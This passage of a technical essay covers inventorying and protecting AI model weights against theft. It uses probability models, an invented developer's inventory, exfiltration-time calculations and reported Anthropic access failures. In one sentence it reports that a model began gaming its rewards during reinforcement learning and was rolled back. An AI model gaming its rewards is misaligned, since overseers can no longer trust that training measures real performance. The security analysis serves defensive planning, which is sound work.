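The deletion date is different from the date a product ends. Anthropic calls a model "retired" when requests to it fail, which doesn't mean that anyone has erased the weights. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the services they operate, so copies of one model may stay in use for different lengths of time. If a holding has no deletion date, the developer should record that instead of leaving the field empty, because a missing date often means that nobody is responsible for the file.

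### Testing and grouping

The developer needs to apply the inclusion test only once to each artifact, since every copy gives a thief the same thing. The result then applies to all holdings of that artifact. A pair that is dangerous only together, such as encrypted weights and their key, needs its own entry. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting the weights and a 2% chance of getting the key. The chance of getting both is 0.1% if the two thefts are independent, but 2% if whoever steals the key can always get the weights as well.

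Separate holdings belong in the same group if a single failure would expose them all. For example, if one administrator's account opens the copies in four data centres, stealing that account's password exposes all four. Holdings can also share an encryption key, a software flaw, a supplier or an employee. The developer should name each group's shared weakness so that a reviewer can question it. Some holdings will belong to more than one group, and then it is clearer to list the possible failures first, followed by the files each would expose.

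Each artifact that passes the test would let a thief reach the dangerous threshold T within the attacker budget B, so the developer can rank these artifacts only by how likely each is to be stolen. Classifiers and other safeguard components need a separate ranking because the developer can replace them after a theft.

### Anthropic's published table of models

Anthropic has published a partial list of this kind. The appendix "Our AI models" in its February 2026 risk report sorts the models Anthropic serves, to customers or to its own staff, into eight categories and describes how people use each one. The table below summarizes the rest of the appendix.

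| Category | Where Anthropic offers it | Ability | Evidence on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Directly and through three cloud companies | Best model; needs ASL-3 protection | Broadly reassuring |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Directly and through three cloud companies | Below Opus 4.6; needs ASL-3 | Broadly reassuring |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Directly and through three cloud companies | Does not need ASL-3 | Broadly reassuring |
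| Legacy models | Directly and through three cloud companies | All below Opus 4.6; some need ASL-3 | Varies |
| Claude Gov | Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds | Presumably similar to the models it comes from | One version tested; others unknown |
| Other fine-tuned models | Directly and through Amazon Bedrock | Presumably similar to the models they come from | Not evaluated |
| Internal models | Inside Anthropic only | None above Opus 4.6 | Most relevant one discussed elsewhere |
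| Small models for narrow purposes | Various | Far below the main products | Not evaluated |

Claude Gov is one of the entries that are very useful for a safety case about theft. Anthropic describes it as Claude with post-training for national security work, which implies that it has its own weights or an adapter and is not just the public model with different filters. Its most capable version was based on Sonnet 4.5. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work on approved networks, and Anthropic did not monitor their use. A reviewer would therefore have to ask the network operators for evidence about access and misuse.

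The entry on other fine-tuned models includes models that customers trained. In February, none of these started from a model more capable than Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considered too weak to need ASL-3. If T is the level of help that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3, the customers' models were probably out of scope, regardless of how many there were or how poorly they were protected. That would change if Anthropic let customers fine-tune a stronger model.

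The table is much less useful for finding files. It covers only models that someone is running, so it omits stored checkpoints and compressed copies of models that already have an entry. The internal category combines models that produce training data, models that score other models' answers and research models. A version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals would be grouped with them, although a thief might want it more than anything else in the table. For legacy models, the table refers to a list of 19 entries that goes back to Claude 1, which Anthropic no longer offers, so a reader can't tell which old models are still running.

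None of the columns gives the number of copies, their size, who can read them or when Anthropic will delete them. The "surfaces" column comes closest to giving a location, but a surface is only a way of reaching a model. The Bedrock entry could cover copies in many data centres, and two surfaces might use the same machines.

The table has these gaps because Anthropic chose its categories to show how people use each model, how capable it is and whether it might have dangerous goals. A model that nobody runs can't pursue goals, so it makes sense to leave stored files out of a table about that risk. But a thief could run a stored model, so an inventory for theft has to include those files.

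Anthropic's August report also describes models mainly by what they do. Its chapter on misalignment concentrates on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and covers all the others in one section. The February report concentrated on Opus 4.6, a public product, so the August report gives outsiders a better view of the most capable internal files. But it mentions the abandoned training branch and the altered snapshot of Opus 4.8 in accounts of a mistake and an experiment, where a reviewer would not look for a list of files.

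The August report also covers events only up to July 15. Anthropic has since released two more versions of Mythos and made the newer one available in GovCloud as well. The published reports can't replace a developer's private inventory, but a reviewer can use them to check it, because every model and surface in them should correspond to at least one holding.

### Whether the weakest holding sets the exposure

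Security engineers often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a case where this is true. Each resident of an island builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so raising any other dike adds no protection.

Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). If security depends on the least careful party, the party with the least to gain from security relative to its cost determines how secure everyone is. A cloud company or testing firm that would lose little if a developer's weights leaked could be that party, even if the developer spends heavily on security.

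Hirshleifer's island describes a single thief who makes one attempt and chooses the easiest target. The chance of a loss is then the chance of theft at the weakest holding, and the others make no difference. But a leading developer may face many thieves over a year, and they may try different holdings. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one holding is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

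where p₁ is the chance that someone steals the first holding during the year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Each bracket is the chance that one holding stays safe, so multiplying them gives the chance that all of them do.

Suppose a developer has nine holdings that each have a 0.5% chance of being stolen and one that has a 10% chance. The table shows how much the developer could gain by better protecting different holdings.

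| Situation | Chance of losing at least one holding |
|---|---|
| Nine holdings at 0.5% and one at 10% | 14.0% |
| The nine become perfectly secure | 10.0% |
| The weak one improves to 0.5% | 4.9% |
| The developer deletes the weak one | 4.4% |

The least protected item mostly determines the exposure. If one of ten files is neglected, bringing it up to the ordinary standard reduces the risk of theft more than making the other nine impossible to steal. A developer that keeps adding protection to its production weights while a copy sits on a poorly protected server is spending its money in the wrong place.

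With many holdings, the total risk can be high even if none is weak compared with the rest. If a developer has 200 independent holdings at 0.5% each, the chance of losing at least one is 63%. About 21 holdings at 0.5% add as much risk as one at 10%. When the individual chances are small, the chance of losing at least one holding is close to their sum, so a developer can judge whether the weakest holding dominates by comparing its chance with the total for all the others. In the example with ten holdings, the weakest has a 10% chance of loss and the other nine total 4.5%.

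A developer with hundreds of well-guarded copies may therefore reduce its exposure more by deleting some of them than by looking for the least protected one. But a popular product needs copies in many places, so deleting them can impair the product, while deleting a forgotten test copy does not.

#### When holdings fail together

The 63% figure assumes that the thefts are independent, but 200 copies of one model probably run on similar software with similar access rules. If the only way to steal any of them is to take over one administrator's account, and the chance of that is 0.5%, then the chance of losing at least one copy is also 0.5%.

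Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Let c be the chance of a shared failure that exposes every copy and q the chance that a thief gets a particular copy in some other way. For n copies,

P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

With c at 0.4%, q at 0.1% and 200 copies, each copy still has about a 0.5% chance of being stolen, but the chance of losing at least one falls from 63% to 18.5%. A developer with many similar copies therefore can't estimate its exposure until it knows what those copies share.

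Sharing matters much less for the ten holdings in the earlier example. If their failures tended to coincide, the total would be between 10% (the weak holding alone) and 14.0% (complete independence).

Putting everything behind one control can reduce the number of separate ways in, but the whole estimate then depends on that control working as expected. If the developer estimates a 0.5% chance of someone taking over the administrator's account and the real chance is 5%, every copy is ten times as exposed as the developer thought.

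Shared failures are more dangerous when they affect several protections on the same file. Two locks that each fail 5% of the time let a thief through 0.25% of the time if they fail independently, but up to 5% of the time if they fail together. Anthropic had a failure of this kind when the setting that switched off its biology classifiers for its vendors also stopped the logging that might have revealed misuse.

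#### Weak holdings that don't matter

A badly guarded file adds nothing to P if a thief can't use it to reach T, so the inclusion test has to come before the ranking. Otherwise, small models and early checkpoints will fill the top of the list, because staff have good reasons to guard them less strictly.

Because the result of the test depends on the threshold and the attacker budget, a developer needs a separate ranking for each combination.

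### An inventory for an invented developer

Tarn Labs and all its figures are invented. It offers a closed model with one trillion parameters. Its safety case sets T at substantial help with a known biological weapon and B at $10 million. Tarn's training costs are the same as in the earlier checkpoint example, so a thief with that budget could finish training only checkpoints from the last 4% of pretraining.

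| Artifact (invented) | Place and custodian | Size | Who can read it | Deletion date | In scope? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights, 16-bit | Production storage, Tarn | 2 TB | 12 engineers | None; kept permanently | Yes | A |
| Retired predecessor, 16-bit | Production storage, Tarn | 1.2 TB | 12 engineers | None; kept permanently | Yes | A |
| Released weights, 4-bit | First cloud company | 0.5 TB | 60 staff of Tarn and the provider | When the product ends | Yes | B |
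| Customer's merged fine-tune | First cloud company | 2 TB | 20 of the provider's staff | When the customer deletes it | Yes | B |
| Released weights, 4-bit | Second cloud company | 0.5 TB | 45 staff of Tarn and the provider | When the product ends | Yes | C |
| Helpful-only model, 16-bit | Research cluster, Tarn | 2 TB | 140 researchers and their AI agents | None set | Yes | D |
| Final pretraining checkpoint with training state | Research cluster, Tarn | 14 TB | 140 researchers and their AI agents | None set | Yes | D |
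| Pre-release snapshot with few refusals, 4-bit | Outside testing firm's server | 0.5 TB | 9 testers | March 31; missed | Yes | E |
| Checkpoint from 80% of the way through pretraining | Old backup system, Tarn | 14 TB | 30 engineers | None set | No; too costly to finish | F |
| Distilled model, 30 billion parameters, 4-bit | Staff laptops, Tarn | 15 GB | All 900 staff | None set | No; falls short of T after further training | G |

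Each group has one main weakness. For simplicity, we assume that a thief who exploits it gets everything in the group, and that the groups fail independently. The last column shows what Tarn's total exposure would be if it eliminated that group's risk and changed nothing else.

| Group (invented) | What its holdings share | Chance of theft in a year | Total exposure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
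| A | Production administrator's account | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| B | First provider's control system | 1% | 11.1% |
| C | Second provider's control system | 1% | 11.1% |
| D | Research cluster's login system | 4% | 8.3% |
| E | Testing firm's server | 6% | 6.4% |

Tarn's total exposure is 12.0%. If Tarn had treated the eight rows in scope as independent, it would have counted some shared weaknesses twice and calculated 16.8%.

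The testing firm's copy, which should have been deleted in March, contributes the most to the exposure, at 6%. Deleting it would nearly halve the total. But it does not dominate as the weak holding did in the example with ten holdings, because the other groups together contribute slightly more. Tarn also has to deal with the research cluster, where 140 people and their agents can read a helpful-only model. Removing both risks would reduce the total to 2.5%.

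Making the production storage perfectly secure would lower the exposure only from 12.0% to 11.6%. Tarn could easily have concentrated on it, because it holds the file most people mean by "the weights".

The old backup matters if the safety case has to cover a thief with $50 million, who could afford to finish training the checkpoint stored there. If the backup has a 3% chance of being stolen and the other items' chances stay the same, the exposure at that budget is 14.6%.

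The distilled model is the easiest file to steal, because 900 people carry copies of it. Suppose the chance of losing at least one copy in a year is 25%. That risk adds nothing to the total as long as Tarn is right that the model falls short of T. If Tarn is wrong, the exposure is 34%, more than all the listed items produce together. A reviewer should therefore most want to see a repeat of the test that took the distilled model off the list, using the best fine-tuning that $10 million can buy.

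## Protecting the listed items and keeping the list accurate

For each holding that passes the inclusion test, a developer can delete the file, move it inside the company's strongest boundary, protect it better where it is, or narrow the safety case so that the argument no longer depends on it. Tarn Labs, the invented developer with a 12.0% yearly chance of losing a dangerous file, has reason to use all four options.

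### Choosing what to do with each item

Deleting a file is the best choice if nobody needs it. Erasing the overdue snapshot on the testing firm's server would cut Tarn's total to 6.4%. Tarn should also ask the firm to confirm that it has cleared its backups. If the snapshot was encrypted and Tarn controls the key, destroying the key makes any forgotten copies unreadable.

Some old checkpoints are worth keeping for a while, even if they look useless. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its rewards, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. A developer that erased old checkpoints immediately could not do this. It can instead schedule them for deletion a few weeks after each run ends, along with any weights from discarded training, which are easy to forget.

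Moving a file to a more secure location works when staff need to use it but don't need their own copy. In RAND's 2024 report on weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues recommended centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. The controls in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* include storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices and encrypting them in storage and in transit. Researchers can still work with a model they can't copy. For example, in its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described research tools that give no direct access to weights.

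Tarn could move its helpful-only model and final checkpoint from the research cluster into production storage. Suppose this doubles the chance of theft from that storage, from 0.5% to 1%, because more people and software would need access to it. With the testing firm's copy already gone, the total risk of theft would still fall from 6.4% to 3.0%. Halving the risk on the research cluster instead would reduce the total only to 4.4%.

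A copy that serves customers from a cloud company's data centre usually has to stay there, so the developer must improve its protection there. Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including approval for access to model deployments, code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. A developer can also change what the partner stores. For example, Tarn could ask its first cloud company to keep the customer's fine-tune as an adapter instead of a merged copy. That would remove a 2 TB file but leave Tarn's total unchanged, because the released weights are behind the same control system.

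Narrowing the safety case's claim can make the argument true, although it doesn't improve security. If Tarn can't secure its old backup system, it can limit the claim to thieves with at most $10 million, who could not afford to finish training the checkpoint stored there. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard similarly excludes states that target the company. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic states that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

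A developer should narrow the claim by limiting which attackers it covers or by changing the threshold, never by excluding files. If the claim covered "all weights except those on the research cluster", the argument would be false, because a thief with an ordinary budget could steal one of the excluded files and use it to reach the dangerous threshold T.

### One standard or several

A single standard, like the one Anthropic applies to all derivatives of a model, is useful mainly because a faulty test can't leave a dangerous file poorly guarded. Suppose a developer has 20 dangerous weight files, each with a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one is 9.5%. If the developer instead uses tiers, and a faulty test moves one of these files to a lower tier where its chance of being stolen is 10%, the chance of losing at least one rises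 to 18.2%.

The argument for tiers is that strict rules for harmless files lead to exceptions, which weaken the rules for dangerous files too. In May 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. If a single standard weakens until each of the 20 dangerous files has a 1% chance of theft, the chance that at least one is stolen is 18.2%, the same as for the tiered system with its mistake.

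It is therefore reasonable to give every new weight file the strictest protection when a job creates it, and to lower it only after the file fails the inclusion test. The person who approves the change should sign it and set a date for repeating the test. Sorting the files that pass into further tiers adds little, since any one of these files would give a thief T. Algorithmic secrets need a separate standard, as RAND's separate security levels for them suggest.

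### Which controls work for which items

The August report lists ten controls on weights, according to the same commentary. They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, hardware security keys, restrictions on where in the cloud staff may store weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not say which.

Limits on outgoing data are unusual because they depend on the size of the file. Anthropic called its version experimental and preliminary in 2025, and expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief could hardly get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into its systems. The time a thief needs is

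t = 8S / R

where S is the size in bytes and R is the limit in bits per second. The table shows the result for a limit of 10 megabits per second, using the sizes of a trillion-parameter model.

| Item | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint with training state | 14 TB | 130 days |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 18.5 days |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 4.6 days |
| Distilled model, 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | 3.3 hours |
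| 10,000 long transcripts | 4 GB | 53 minutes |
| Small adapter | 2 GB | 27 minutes |
| Code for a training method | 50 MB | 40 seconds |

The row for transcripts assumes 100,000 tokens in each, at four bytes per token.

The bandwidth limit helps only if the developer notices the transfer before it finishes. If noticing takes a week, the limit has to be below about 26 megabits per second to protect the 2 TB file, and below 6.6 to protect the 4-bit copy. With a limit of 10, the developer would notice in time if a thief copied the original weights, but not if the thief quantized them first. Since quantizing takes little skill, the developer should set the limit for the smallest copy that still reaches T.

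Outgoing traffic is hard to limit on a public product because a cluster that serves a popular model may need to send more than ten megabits per second, which is enough for about 300,000 tokens of plain text each second. Research and storage clusters have less legitimate traffic, so a developer can set much lower limits there. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so the network routes left to examine are the permitted exceptions. Network controls do not stop someone from physically removing a disk.

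Two-person approval works the same way for a 2 GB file as for a 2 TB one. Under Anthropic's system, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. But the system protects only the files that the developer has placed behind it, which excludes an adapter in an ordinary project folder. The developer also can't require a colleague's approval for software accounts that load weights all day, so it has to keep the number of those accounts small. Anthropic reported in August that it had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

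The most useful control for techniques is compartmentalisation, which means giving each role only the information it needs. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included planting fake model weights, which nobody doing ordinary work has a reason to open. These traps can reveal a thief who is searching for files, but not an employee who takes a training method to a new job.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each control can do.

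| Control | Full weight files | Adapters and small models | Stored transcripts | Algorithmic secrets | Keys and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong if set for the smallest useful copy | Weak | Weak for small collections | Almost none | None |
| Two-person approval | Strong | Strong if the developer includes them | Awkward, because many staff need logs | Covers documents, not memory | Useful when issuing a key |
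| Restricted storage | Strong | Strong if nobody keeps local copies | Strong | Covers documents and code | Covers stored keys |
| Compartmentalisation | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strongest available | Limits what each key can reach |
| Fake files as traps | Can reveal a search | Can reveal a search | Can reveal a search | Documents only | Fake keys can reveal misuse |

A developer that relies mainly on limiting outgoing data will protect its largest files best and do little for the rest of the list.

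### Access without safeguards

Anthropic's two access failures in 2026, involving the contractors' API key and the missing biology filters, let people outside the company use its models without some of the usual safeguards, even though nobody took a weight file.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors' route stayed open for several weeks. While that route reached Mythos Preview, the model ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic's 90-minute response began only after an outside tip arrived.

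The developer needs to list the routes to its models as well as the weights. Even a perfect inventory of weights would not have revealed anything wrong, because the weights of Mythos Preview stayed where they belonged. An entry for this platform would have recorded which models its keys gave access to, which safeguards applied and who could get a key.

The larger failure lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and came from a setting meant only for internal use. It affected all traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to models and rate the answers. Most of the roughly 50,000 people with access could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors who employed them also vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who want help with known chemical or biological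 weapons. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

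That conclusion is plausible, though it rests on a search by one model and a manual reading of 92 transcripts. The effect on the safety argument was larger than the apparent harm. Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were off, and now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Because of the discovery, it also thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist elsewhere.

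This kind of access is less dangerous than a stolen file in one respect, because the developer can end it, but it can be much easier to get. In 2025, a person could have sought access to an unguarded model by applying for a job instead of breaking into a data centre. An access route belongs on the list if it passes the same test as a safeguard component. For each route, the developer should record which models it gives access to, which safeguards it bypasses, who vets the users and whether anyone would see a warning.

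### Why protecting weights is getting harder

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, published on August 14, covers weight security. According to commentary on the report, the company expects protecting weights to get harder for three reasons. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity at outside providers. Stealing weights becomes more attractive as stricter customer checks, longer data retention and defences against distillation close off other ways to get a model's abilities. And AI models' abilities are improving faster than defences, so attackers may become too sophisticated for current defences to stop reliably.

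Anthropic's actions suggest that it takes security seriously. In April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The team cited the appeal of Mythos to well-resourced attackers, the number of AI agents working inside the company and the pace of new infrastructure. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. thezvi objects that the protections are still only at ASL-3, even though the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

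More providers mean more holdings that could be stolen, and more motivated or skilled attackers are more likely to steal each one. Last year's estimates of theft risk will therefore tend to be too low, even if nothing on the list has changed.

### When to reopen the list

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Regular reviews like this are useful, but the February report appeared nine months after the filters stopped running and still missed the gap. A developer should also review its list whenever an event could change what belongs on it.

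| Event | What can change | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New training run, or a late stage of a current one | New variants appear, and checkpoints become cheap enough to finish | Tracing of files and the inclusion test |
| New partner, data centre or testing firm | New holdings and new shared weaknesses | Records, grouping and ranking |
| New compression format | Files shrink, and unlearned knowledge may return | Ability tests in that format, and limits on outgoing data |
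| Stronger public model | The cost of reaching T without theft falls | The test for every item, including excluded ones |
| Cheaper chips or better public training methods | The attacker budget buys more | The test for excluded items |
| New key, exemption or safeguard setting | A route to an unguarded model may open | The list of routes |
| Theft, near miss or wrong test result | Other items may have the same fault | A search for similar cases |

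A new compression format can make a model faster to steal even if the developer never uses it. If someone found a way to store a model at 2 bits per weight without much loss, the trillion-parameter model would shrink to about 0.25 TB. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could send that in 2.3 days instead of 4.6.

The release of a stronger public model that falls just short of T can make additions to the list necessary as well as removals possible. An unpublished training method or a collection of transcripts that was harmless when the best public model was weak might now be enough to bring the new model to T. Developers will naturally look for items to remove after such a release, but the additions are more urgent.

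Staff will forget some of these reviews unless ordinary work triggers them. Anthropic's 2024 plans required engineers to define new production infrastructure in code and have the security team review any changes. A developer could require an inventory entry in the same review, so that nobody can start a new cluster that holds weights without listing it. It could also require an entry for any setting that switches off safeguards, and make each setting expire unless someone renews it.

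### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor who only reads the developer's report can miss a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future. Their review was about misalignment, but a reviewer of weight security who had only a report to read would have the same difficulty, because the report would omit any file its writers didn't know about.

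Reviewers can find more when they have access to working records. For the same report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. A company's own model is not an independent auditor, but the exercise suggests what a person with the same access might find.

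An auditor of the list should ask for:

- **The full inventory and a search of storage.** The auditor should pick files from storage at random and look for them in the inventory. If 300 randomly chosen weight files are all listed, the share of unlisted ones is probably below 1%. With 10,000 files, that could still leave nearly 100 off the list.
- **The tests behind each exclusion.** The most important are for files that many people can read. The auditor should check that the testers removed refusals, used the best public methods and spent the whole attacker budget.
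- **A month of access records for one dangerous file.** Each access by a person should match an approval, and the auditor should ask about every software account and AI agent that can read the file without one.
- **All current exceptions.** These include accounts that skip approval, settings that switch off filters or logs, and network routes exempt from the limits. The auditor should see who approved each and when it expires.
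- **A trial theft.** The developer can place a harmless file the size of a 4-bit copy beside the real weights and ask a red team to get it out. The time before anyone notices is the figure that the limit on outgoing data depends on.
- **Evidence from partners.** A contract shows only what a partner promised. The auditor needs the partner's own access records, proof of deletion, and a clear answer on whether its staff count as insiders, which was the point in dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers.
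- **The redacted caveats.** A developer has good reason to keep weaknesses out of a public report, but an auditor can't judge a control without them.

The trial theft is probably the most informative of these because it tests the controls together, as a thief would, and a developer can't pass it with documentation alone.

### Wording the scope claim

After all this work, the safety case still needs a few sentences that state what the developer is claiming. "The weights are secure" doesn't specify the files, the attacker or the period. Tarn could write something like this, assuming that it has deleted the testing firm's copy and moved its research files:

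Tarn Labs expects that, during 2027, nobody with a budget of $10 million or less will reach threshold T by stealing an item in inventory version 14 or by using a listed route without its safeguards. It estimates a 3.0% chance of losing at least one listed weight file during the year. The inventory covers all weight files that Tarn or its partners hold, including untested ones, except those that have failed the inclusion test. It also covers any adapters, transcripts, methods, safeguard components and access routes that pass the test. The claim does not cover attackers with larger budgets, including states, or models that others train from scratch. It relies on approved staff at two cloud companies being honest and keeping their accounts secure. Tarn will repeat the relevant tests within 14 days of any event on its review list, and will withdraw the claim if it confirms the theft of a listed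 weight file.

The budget and the threshold make the claim testable, and the version number lets a reviewer check it against a particular list. Treating untested files as listed keeps new checkpoints covered while staff wait for test results. Mentioning routes extends the claim to failures like the two at Anthropic, which a claim about theft alone would not cover.

The 3.0% figure covers only weight files. Tarn has no comparable figure for its methods or access routes, and inventing one would mislead the reader. It would be better to state how many people know each listed method and how many can use each route.

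Withdrawing the claim after a theft would not recover the file. Tarn could keep its service running, but it would have to assume in its safety case that an outsider has an unguarded copy. If the thief published the file, it would become public material under the inclusion test, and other developers would have to review their lists too.
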